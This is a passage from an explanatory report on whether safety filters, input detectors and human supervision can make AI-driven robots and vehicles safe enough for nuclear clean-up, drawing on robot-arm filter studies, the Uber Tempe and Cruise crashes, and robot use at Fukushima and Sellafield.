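Related methods have reached robot arms, where researchers can run thousands of trials and count what the safeguard costs. They usually use a safety filter, which changes the AI's command as little as possible instead of handing control to a backup. Many filters use a *control barrier function*. In a simple version, *h* is the distance between the arm and an obstacle, and the filter allows only commands for which

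rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

If *α* is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is half a metre away, at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm away, and not at all once it touches. When the AI commands a faster approach, the filter substitutes the closest permitted command. The arm can then slide past a drum where a Simplex monitor might have stopped it. The guarantee assumes that the arm follows its commands promptly and that the filter has the correct distance.

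Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, compared two filters on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, the model had to move objects around a scene with obstacles in the way. One filter, from *VLSA* (2025), keeps the gripper away from a single obstacle. The other, designed by Wilkinson and colleagues, protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. Each method had 1,600 runs, and the published rates imply the following outcomes:

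| Outcome | No filter | Gripper filter | Full-body filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, no collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| Task done, with a collision | 30.8% | 13.7% | 3.4% |
| Task not done, no collision | 4.8% | 18.6% | 39.1% |
| Task not done, with a collision | 46.1% | 13.3% | 5.4% |

Both filters made the robot safer and more useful, so safety does not always reduce performance. The robot finished 49% of its tasks without a filter, 68% with the gripper filter, and 56% with the full-body filter. The filters helped because a robot that knocks things over often ruins its own work.

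The trade-off appears again in the last two. The full-body filter cut collisions from 27% of runs to 9%, but the robot finished fewer tasks, and in 39% of runs it avoided collisions but got nothing done. If a finished task is worth one point, the stricter filter is better when the penalty for a collision is more than about 0.7 points. A collision in an office kitchen might be close to that threshold, but one next to a drum of plutonium waste would clearly exceed it.

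How much the filter reduces performance also depends on the task. In the group of tasks that varied the target object, the full-body filter lowered the success rate from 49.5% to 39%. Successful runs took about 9% more steps overall. Wilkinson and colleagues saw the filter push the model off its path, and the model then sometimes tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. They also demonstrated the full-body filter on a real arm but gave no success rates.

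*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a safety filter covering a robot arm's gripper, wrist and forearm near an obstacle that could move. Across six simulated conditions, the filter cut the share of runs that disturbed the obstacle from 66% to 27%, while task success fell only from 63% to 61%. On a real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. With a closely related filter and a stationary obstacle, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 22%.

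All these filters are weak safety devices. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, the unfiltered model collided in 77% of runs and the full-body filter still allowed collisions in 9%, so roughly one in nine of the dangerous runs still ended in a collision. The loosest safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows at most one failure in ten demands. The simulated scenes were deliberately awkward and some collisions were light touches, but they happened despite the filter's mathematical guarantee, which covers only obstacles that the sensors have found and assumes that the robot's grip doesn't slip.

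Better sensing prevents some failures. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the robot disturbed the obstacle in 30% of runs when the filter had only the obstacle's starting position, 22% when cameras tracked the obstacle, and 18% when the filter had its exact shape and position. The failures that remained with exact information may be partly due to the filter not guarding the elbow or upper arm.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

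A monitor that checks distances and speeds can work without information about why the AI is wrong. When the danger is a bad judgement, such as putting an item in the wrong waste category, the operator would like a warning that the AI's input is unlike its training data. Researchers have built many detectors for this. Some use the AI's outputs and internal values, while others require changes to the AI. Adelard concludes that nobody should rely heavily on them yet.

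The detectors have to learn what counts as familiar from the training data, so they are hard to assure for the same reasons as the AI. They also rely on the mix of examples in training matching the mix in use. Adelard notes that some detectors make the AI less accurate.

False alarms make things worse. Suppose the arm makes 20,000 picks a year and 1 in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar item. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other picks would give 18 real warnings, miss 2 unfamiliar items and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 57 would be real, and F-16 pilots might have switched off their system after a single false alarm.

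How much false alarms matter depends on what they interrupt. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to notice a person is far worse than reopening unnecessarily. If the arm can set an uncertain item aside in a few seconds, 1,000 false alarms disrupt the plant very little, but if each one stops the line until someone checks it, staff will probably start to ignore them.

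An operator can also make the surroundings easier to monitor. Adelard suggests adding lighting and checking that it stays bright enough. A plant could also fix the camera in place, clean the lens on a schedule and tip out less waste at a time. These measures narrow the range of images the AI might receive, and each is easy to verify.

### When stopping is not safe

Braking works in the earlier example because a stationary arm is usually harmless. Hobbs and colleagues list machines that can't simply stop to be safe. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup might be to circle in clear air, while a spacecraft might move to a safe orbit. Such backups may only be safe for a limited time, since a circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel. A nuclear plant has a similar problem, because its reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and must still be cooled.

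If the system has no safe state it can enter immediately, the monitor has to steer it through a safe recovery, and engineers have to prove that the recovery works. The further the system has to go to reach safety, the earlier the monitor must act and the more often it will interrupt the AI unnecessarily. For a job that only the AI can do, the only possible recovery may be handing over to a person.

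Sometimes the filter cannot find a safe command. Wilkinson and colleagues note that an obstacle can move so fast that the arm cannot avoid it without exceeding its speed limits. When Agarwal's filter finds no safe command, it carries out the AI's original command and records the event. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but a plant would need a certified backup for such cases.

### Harms without a clear boundary

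All the successful monitors above enforce a measurable limit, such as height above the ground or distance from an obstacle. Sorting nuclear waste includes a different kind of harm, because the arm has to touch the waste and Agarwal's filter protects only objects that the robot should never touch. In Wilkinson and colleagues' demonstration, the software removed the object to be picked up, and the place to put it, from the filter's map of obstacles, so the filter guarded everything on the table except that object. If the object is a fragile canister, it needs a force limiter or something similar to protect it.

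The filter also depends on something else to identify each object. Agarwal uses another vision-language model for this, and in 6 of 624 runs in one condition the model named the wrong object, so the filter guarded that object instead. The safeguard therefore relied on a learned component, though it was meant to make up for the weaknesses of learned components. The whiskers on Anderson and Dennis's pond robot avoid this problem because their switches work without identifying what they touch.

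Some researchers would train the filter to apply limits that people state in ordinary words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that such filters reduced collisions, but those using camera images still had high collision rates in two of the tasks. Filters given the exact positions of obstacles kept the robot safe more reliably. Adelard accepts that some AI may be so complex that only another AI system, perhaps a simpler one, can monitor it. The operator then has to assure that system as well, and faces the same trade-off with it.

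The problem is easier when nothing has to happen immediately. Conventional software can test an AI's design for a shielding wall before anyone builds it, or run the arm's planned moves in a simulated copy of the cell. Adelard points out that the AI can then be useful even if it fails most of the time, because one good design is enough. However, these checks can only catch problems that somebody thought to test for.

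## Whether human supervision can make up for missing assurance

When nobody can estimate how often an AI system will make mistakes, or build a monitor to catch them, companies usually promise that a person will stay in charge. This is probably the most common justification for early use. It is a good justification for some jobs and nearly worthless for others, depending mainly on what the person has to do and how much time they have to do it.

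### Commanding, approving and watching

Adelard describes three levels of human oversight. With a "human in command", the AI acts only on request and does only the specified task. For example, a supervisor tells the sorting arm to pick up one pipe, and the arm does so and stops. With a "human in the loop", a person approves all the AI's decisions, or the important ones, so the arm might show its chosen grasp on a screen and wait for approval. With a "human on the loop", the arm works continuously while a person watches and can intervene.

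Whether human supervision can make up for missing assurance depends mostly on what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If a robot arm waits for a command or approval before it moves, a distracted supervisor only delays work, but an arm that needs no approval keeps moving without the safeguard at a time when it may be needed.

Adelard thinks approval is the most realistic arrangement for AI in nuclear plants. It would reserve direct command for more critical jobs or for the first months of a new system. It warns that approval may not suit fast decisions or large volumes of data. A person can't approve each change made by a system that adjusts a valve many times a second. The sorting arm is slow enough for approval to work. A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each of 20,000 picks a year would need about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work.

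Approval also adds little assurance if the supervisor can't recognise a bad grasp. If she and the AI rely on the same camera image, a smeared lens may hide a sharp edge from both. A second camera would help her more than an explanation from the AI because, according to Adelard, current "explainable" AI does not produce explanations that people can rely on to be correct and understandable.

### Four steps against the clock

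To stop an accident, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. These steps happen in sequence, and the supervisor has to finish all of them before the accident happens.

Take the arm again, moving towards a drum half a metre away, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s². Suppose an alert supervisor needs 1 second to notice the movement, 2 seconds to see that the arm is heading for the drum and not for the pipe beside it, 1 second to decide and half a second to press the stop button. The formula for stopping distance then gives the highest speed at which she could prevent a collision:

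| Who stops the arm | Reaction time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | 0.2 s | 107 cm/s |
| Supervisor who stops the arm at any surprise | 1.5 s | 32 cm/s |
| Supervisor who diagnoses the problem first | 4.5 s | 11 cm/s |
| Supervisor who is busy with something else | 30 s | 1.7 cm/s |

The arm, moving at the speed that is safe with the automatic monitor, would reach the drum in less than half a second, before the supervisor had noticed anything. More training would hardly change that. The plant could slow the arm down, or tell her to stop it first and diagnose the problem afterwards. Stopping first works only if a stationary arm is safe and unnecessary stops cause little disruption.

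### The hardest work with the least practice

These reaction times are for a supervisor who is paying attention and knows what to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself undermines both attention and knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, including emergencies.

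Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge wrote that an expert who has spent years watching a computer do the job may have become a beginner again. When this operator takes over, the readings swing, and it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged the controls. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. In manually run plants, staff might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

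Watching doesn't keep people ready either. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

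She also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is odd to ask a person to check those decisions as they happen. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Checking a learned component is harder still, because there are no written rules to compare its decisions with.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their staff rarely intervene. This need might not be obvious at a sorting plant at first, because its first supervisors would have sorted waste by hand, but their successors would lack that experience.

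### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for driverless testing killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A supervisor sat in the driver's seat, and Uber relied on her to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

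| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle | Already looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
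| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for a second, with no alarm | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, which would have shown that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its supervisors to expect them.

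The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

An alarm could not have replaced the supervisor's attention, because she had to notice the danger before the software did to prevent the collision. By a rough calculation, the car was about 22 metres from the woman it hit when the software recognised the emergency, and it needed about 21 metres to stop with its brakes fully on. Even if an alarm had sounded at that moment, the supervisor could only have reduced the speed of the impact, because the car would have kept moving while she reacted.

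Uber had removed or limited other safeguards. During automated driving tests, it switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, the built-in braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also limited its own software's emergency braking to prevent false alarms from causing violent stops. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

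Each of these decisions had a practical reason but made the car more dependent on one person. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its supervisors as contributing causes.

The operator broke a clear rule against using phones, so the crash may be weak evidence about conscientious supervisors. But Uber had caught 18 others breaking the same rule in under a year, even though it rarely checked the videos from its in-car cameras. She had completed that route 73 times in driverless mode, and the NTSB called long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop properly monitoring a machine that seldom fails. One crash can't show how common this is, but it does show that a rule offers little protection if nobody enforces it.

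Uber resumed testing that December with two people in each car, the Volvo safety systems switched on, and a camera that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also limited the cars to 25 mph. Braking distance at that speed is about a third of what it is at 45 mph, so the supervisor has more time to intervene.

### A better AI gets a less attentive supervisor

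The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. This creates a trap for anyone writing a safety case. Suppose a supervisor approves each of the sorting arm's 20,000 picks a year. The catch rates here are invented:

| Version of the AI | Dangerous grips proposed each year | Share the supervisor catches | Dangerous grips that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
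| Early, wrong once in 100 picks | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Improved, wrong once in 10,000 picks | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |

The improved version is much safer overall. But if the operator measured the supervisor's 90% catch rate with the early version and reused it for the improved one, the safety case would predict only 0.2 dangerous grips a year, a seventh of the actual number. The operator can't multiply the effects of the AI's improvement and the supervisor's checking, because the two are not independent.

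An operator could measure how often staff catch bad grasps by adding prepared ones to the approval queue. Bainbridge warned against making a computer seem to fail more often than it does, because staff would stop trusting it. Telling staff about the tests might reduce this problem, and some distrust is reasonable when nobody knows how reliable the AI is.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

A recent study measured what happens to experts who get used to AI in colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in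 the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter might explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which they took to mean that even highly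 skilled doctors are affected. The larger fall at those centres could also be partly chance, because a centre that happened to have an unusually good first three months would tend to fall back anyway.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. According to Scientific American, the researchers think constant use of such tools can make doctors "less motivated, less focused". If that is the cause, extra practice may not be enough.

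The AI still seems to help. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If both figures applied to one clinic, the clinic would have to use the AI in more than about 43% of examinations to detect adenomas in more patients than before. That threshold would be higher if the doctors in those trials had also become worse at working without the AI. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that AI still finds more cancers overall, but that it could be a problem if the people overseeing it put less effort into their own decisions.

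The study measured how well doctors performed without AI. It didn't test whether they corrected the AI's mistakes while using it, so it is most relevant to plants that would return to manual work if the AI failed. ONR reports that workers currently put no waste in the wrong category, but an operator can't assume that the same people will sort as accurately by hand after a year of letting AI do it.

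### Handing over control

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor needs a safe way to take control. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025), four engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald argue that AI should get a large share of control in a nuclear plant only if the risk of passing control between AI and people, in either direction, is acceptable. They consider one arrangement in which the AI does routine work and shares responsibility with a person, and another in which it runs nearly everything under a person's supervision. In both, certain warning signs, such as a reading outside its safe range, should trigger a handover to the person.

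They worked through the ways a handover could go wrong. A person might keep studying a warning sign instead of taking over, or take over without understanding the state of the plant. The AI might ask for help only after the critical phase had begun. A person might give control back to the AI while the warning signs were still there, or start a takeover without completing it.

A similar problem occurred without AI at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, when staff did not properly complete a change from automatic to manual control of a control rod, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. That is much longer than the seconds in Tempe, but much shorter than the quarter of an hour or more that Bainbridge's manual operators took to get a feel for their plant.

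Mascherona and colleagues also include phases that only the machine can control safely, where a person creates the hazard by taking over. A promise that staff can always override the AI isn't reassuring then. They recommend fixed handover procedures with backups, better training and displays, and AI systems that people can understand well enough to avoid trusting them too much.

Their work is a desk analysis. It assumes that the AI is suitable for the job and does not estimate how often these failures would happen. They suggest applying the method next to automated reactor start-up. A good handover procedure can't help if nobody realises that a handover is needed, and Adelard notes that a wrong but highly plausible output may show no symptoms.

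### Slow work at a distance

Bainbridge thought people could safely shut down a process manually if it could be left alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

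Much nuclear clean-up work is slow enough for people to supervise. Sorting pipe in a sealed cell can wait a day, and an arm that puts a piece in the wrong tray can usually pick it up again. With remote control, a person directs the arm from behind shielding and watches through cameras. This gives the worker most of the radiation protection that an autonomous arm would, and no learned component chooses the movements. Sellafield's glovebox trial worked this way, but a single trial is only modest evidence for remote control, and it provides no evidence of how well people would catch an AI's mistakes.

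Remote control also weakens the case for autonomy as a way to reduce workers' radiation dose. If an AI arm cuts their collective dose by 16 person-millisieverts a year and a remotely controlled arm would cut it by nearly as much, the operator can't count the whole reduction as a benefit of the AI. The AI's advantages over remote control are mostly speed and lower staff costs.

A plant can get some of that speed back by requiring approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo. The arm could move ordinary pipes freely inside a strong cell but wait for approval before cutting open a canister. With three cuts a day and two minutes to check each one, approval would take six minutes a day. The engineers would still have to show that the moves made without approval were harmless, and that the arm stopped safely if it lost its connection to the supervisor.

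It will then be tempting to have one person supervise several robots, much as Uber halved the crew in each car to run more cars. If the robots wait for approval, they will be delayed whenever the supervisor is busy. If they don't wait, some will be working with nobody watching.

### When supervision counts as a control

An operator who relies on a supervisor in a safety case should have to produce evidence about her work, just as it would for a force limiter:

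| What has to be true | Evidence an operator could collect |
|---|---|
| She can see the mistake without relying on the AI | Trials with prepared faults, using a separate camera or detector |
| She has time to notice, diagnose, decide and act | Timed trials late in a shift, compared with the fastest dangerous fault |
| Her action makes the plant safe | Tests of the stop and handover, including with a load in the gripper |
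| She stays attentive and keeps her skills | Regular manual work, and repeat trials after months of using the AI |

Under the failure-free rule, an operator needs about 30 independent trials without a miss to show that a supervisor misses fewer than 1 dangerous fault in 10, and about 300 to show fewer than 1 in 100. The operator would have to repeat the trials as staff and software changed. A claim of 1 in 10 therefore looks practical for slow work, but a much stricter one would be hard to keep up to date. Supervision at the 1 in 10 level could be a useful extra layer of protection around an arm in a strong cell, but it is far too weak to justify an AI whose mistakes could contaminate the neighbourhood. Without such trials, the cautious course is to treat the supervisor as the 2023 sandbox group treated the AI, and assume that she will miss the fault.

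## What delay and haste have cost in practice

An operator can err by keeping a new machine out of service when people would have been safer with it, or by using it before it is safe. People who want robots sooner often point to Fukushima, where workers went into places that robots should have entered. Those who want more evidence first can point to a driverless taxi that dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

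### The robots Japan threw away

When a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan had no robot of its own ready to enter the reactor buildings, although it had previously built six for such accidents. Asahi Shimbun's *Japanese robots long gone before Fukushima accident* describes what happened to them. The government spent 3 billion yen on the robots after a chain reaction at a fuel plant in Tokai killed two workers in 1999, and manufacturers delivered them in 2001. The robots could withstand 10 sieverts an hour, a dose rate that would give a person the British annual limit for workers in about seven seconds.

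In December 2002 a task force that included executives from TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, and another power company decided that the robots would rarely be used. They were slow and had a limited range, and the task force believed that people could still work in a damaged plant. Employees at the utilities had asked the makers whether accidents would happen at nuclear plants at all. The robots' storage period ran out in 2006. One went to a science museum, and a citizens' group took another apart to teach children.

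Some of the objections were fair. A Nikkei article presented in *Japan's Decline as a Robotics Superpower* (Sakai, 2011) reports that the developers had only about seven months to build the prototypes. Industry evaluators found the remote control unreliable and the machines too large for cramped reactor buildings. The one-year budget left no money for maintenance or trained crews. But a French company that made one of the six built another robot to the same design for Germany, where it was still in service in 2011. Its German owner, a company funded mainly by power utilities, had about 30 trained operators.

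The Japanese utilities rejected the robots because they were too confident that the reactors were safe, not because they doubted the safety of the robots. "We did not imagine that serious accidents could take place," one member of the task force told the Asahi Shimbun afterwards. More caution about the reactors would have given the utilities a reason to keep the robots.

### What worked in 2011 and what didn't

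The first machines to start work were mostly ordinary equipment under remote control. *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning* (Asama, 2021) reports that concrete pumps with long remotely controlled arms began putting water into the Unit 4 building on 22 March. Contractors began clearing rubble with unmanned diggers and trucks on 6 April and removed about 20,000 cubic metres in seven months.

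The first robots to enter the Fukushima reactor buildings were American PackBots, on 17 April 2011, 37 days after the tsunami. In many places they measured radiation that would soon have killed a person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan looks abroad for high-tech help at Fukushima plant* (2011). They had spent weeks on standby because of fears that heat and radiation would stop them working, according to Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear*. PackBots were available because soldiers already used them. Their maker had sold the US military more than 3,500 PackBots and similar machines, while Japan had a few dozen trial models.

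One of those Japanese models, Quince, followed in June, after its developers had written user manuals and checked that it could withstand the radiation. Its first mission, to sample water in a basement and install a gauge, failed. It then carried out several useful surveys, but in October it lost communication on its way back from the fifth floor of Unit 2 and never returned. A floor-cleaning robot barely reduced the radiation in Unit 3. When a four-legged robot ran into trouble during another survey, engineers studied the problem, proposed a modification and completed the survey, a small example of a machine improving through use.

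People did much of the remaining work. Fortune (2013) quotes a local councillor as saying that untrained labourers had scooped up highly radioactive water with dustpans, dashing in and out to limit their exposure.

People steered the robots that went inside, so we can learn little from the exposure of workers who had no robot about how much evidence to demand from a learned component. The closest thing to autonomy in Asama's account is the trucks and forklifts that carried rubble from Unit 3 to a store about a kilometre away. Kajima, the contractor, announced in 2013 that it had fully automated the journey. Because the road and vehicles were known, this is an easy case for assurance, much like the fixed-path arm.

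### Nine-tenths of a gram

Removal of the melted fuel at Fukushima has been extremely slow. AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026) reports that around 880 tons of hazardous material remain in the plant. By October 2026, TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams in two trials, or about a billionth of that amount, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

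TEPCO had hoped to begin full-scale debris removal in the early 2030s but has postponed it until at least 2037. The government and the company still aim to finish decommissioning by 2051, as The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026) reports. If removal starts in 2037 and lasts until 2051, they will have to remove about 63 tons a year, or 170 kilograms a day.

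The newest machine is a remotely operated arm, 22 metres long and 4.6 tons in weight. TEPCO had hoped to use it as early as the summer of 2026, but put it into Unit 2 on 2 October. For about six months it will cut away rails and cables with water jets and film the interior, so that engineers can design the next equipment. TEPCO expects to collect several more grams of fuel debris in 2027.

At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, rubble from the 2011 explosion still covers the upper floors. *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris* (Suzuki, 2026) explains that workers must clear it before removing 392 spent fuel assemblies from the pool, and that TEPCO must build new storage for the rubble. Faster approval of robots would not remove the need to build that storage or to find out what lies beneath a melted reactor.

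### Robots at Sellafield

Sellafield, which has no melted reactors, has been able to introduce robots gradually. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes how the site first tried out Spot, a four-legged robot, and identified suitable jobs for it. In 2023–24 staff sent a customised Spot into a highly radioactive area, where it inspected routes that people could previously walk only in full protective equipment. In 2025 they controlled a Spot from outside the licensed site.

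The next job for robots at Sellafield may be swabbing. Safety staff there wipe hundreds of surfaces a day with paper filters to check for contamination. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a trial in which a Spot robot copied an operator's hand movements and brought back a sample of blue chalk from a mock spill. The trial shows the robot can do the job, but a controlled test with chalk can't measure how often it would miss real contamination.

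Sellafield is also replacing some of its most unpleasant manual work. It has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some of them 60 years old. Workers in air-fed suits have cut them up by hand, but Sellafield Ltd now has a fully remote method that uses robotics and laser cutting. The plutonium stores will need even more automation. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* reports that a year of tests has ended on four automated lines, which have 50 gloveboxes between them. The lines should start operating in 2029 and will process more than 30,000 packages. Repacking stored plutonium is dangerous but much more predictable than sorting unknown waste, so a year of tests can cover much more of what will happen in operation.

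The benefits are hard to measure. NEI Magazine reports that decommissioning has sped up because Spot can stay in dangerous areas longer than people can. In The Herdwick's *World first demonstration at Sellafield* (2025), a Sellafield manager says that the trial of a robot arm in a working glovebox finished months early and "significantly under budget". The largest published figure, for the sludge application in ONR's sandbox, is only a forecast. None of these claims includes the radiation dose that workers avoided, which is the figure that matters most to the argument about delay.

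### What holds nuclear robots back

Radiation can make a robot's computer malfunction and its power circuits fail, so a factory robot may break down in a reactor building. Accident-response robots also need repeated practice in realistic conditions, which rarely exist outside an accident. Sakai considers this the main problem in Japan and thinks only strong government support could have solved it. Custom-built machines are expensive to maintain, and the Japanese utilities didn't want to buy any.

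Organisation matters at least as much. Asama writes that in the first weeks at Fukushima, TEPCO could not keep track of which robots existed, and robot builders did not fully understand what the plant needed. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* also lists organisation and operation among its main lessons. Germany and France had solved this decades earlier with standing teams that can get equipment and trained people to an accident within 24 hours. Asama thinks regular use is the key to keeping emergency robots ready.

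Regulation does slow some projects, as Fingleton's examples show, but it explains little of the delay in these cases:

| Delay | Main causes | Would quicker approval have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's six robots never entered service | Utilities saw no need; slow, bulky prototypes; no money for upkeep | No, because no regulator had refused them |
| PackBots waited for weeks in 2011 | Doubts about heat and radiation | Probably not |
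| Quince entered only in June 2011 | Manuals and radiation checks | Perhaps slightly |
| Large-scale removal of melted fuel | High radiation, blocked access, little knowledge of the interior | Not much |
| Clearing Unit 1 | Heavy wreckage and too little storage | Not much |

Most of these delays were in remote-controlled equipment. A robotic arm that chose its own grasps would face the same practical obstacles and also need a safety case that is much harder to make, so regulation could well become a larger cause of delay as robots gain autonomy.

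### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, ran her over and stopped. It then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The woman had walked in front of the taxi against the signal moments earlier. The taxi kept accelerating because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time, although California law requires drivers to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk. The software was tracking both her and the Nissan but could not represent a collision between them.

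She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have been just enough to avoid her, but the software took about half a second to brake hard. The taxi had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

A twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi started moving again. Its software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull out of traffic after a side impact. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because its wheels were slipping. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not recognise them.

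The first impact may have been hard to prevent, since a real system needs some time to react, but the dragging would have been easy to prevent. The taxi had already asked a remote support centre for guidance and only had to wait for the answer. Waiting would have blocked a lane, probably for a few minutes. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have told its taxis to move quickly because the city had complained about them blocking traffic. Engineers had chosen "out of the traffic lane" as a safe state, but moving there was dangerous for someone under the car.

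Cruise was also expanding. California had allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge passengers for driverless rides that August. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited the size of Cruise's fleet. Cruise still planned to launch in Los Angeles and other cities.

Cruise could say in its defense that this was its first injury to a pedestrian in over five million miles. But by the failure-free rule, five million miles without such an injury would show only that the rate was below about one per 1.7 million miles. The record also gave no evidence of what the taxi would do with a person underneath it, because that had never happened before.

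### What Cruise left out

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees, including some who briefed regulators that day, had learned that the taxi had dragged the woman. In a report that Cruise (2024) released, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff tried to play a full video of the crash in these meetings and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended before the taxi hit her.

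Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, and it did not interview the regulators. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the US Attorney's Office for Northern California, announced that Cruise had later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed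 to a civil penalty of $1.5 million, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*.

The omissions matter to anyone who wants to learn from early use, because Cruise left out the most important part of its worst crash.

### Recalls of medical AI

Medical devices are a better source than a single crash for studying how often companies release AI too early, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of both approvals and recalls. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require new trials on people.

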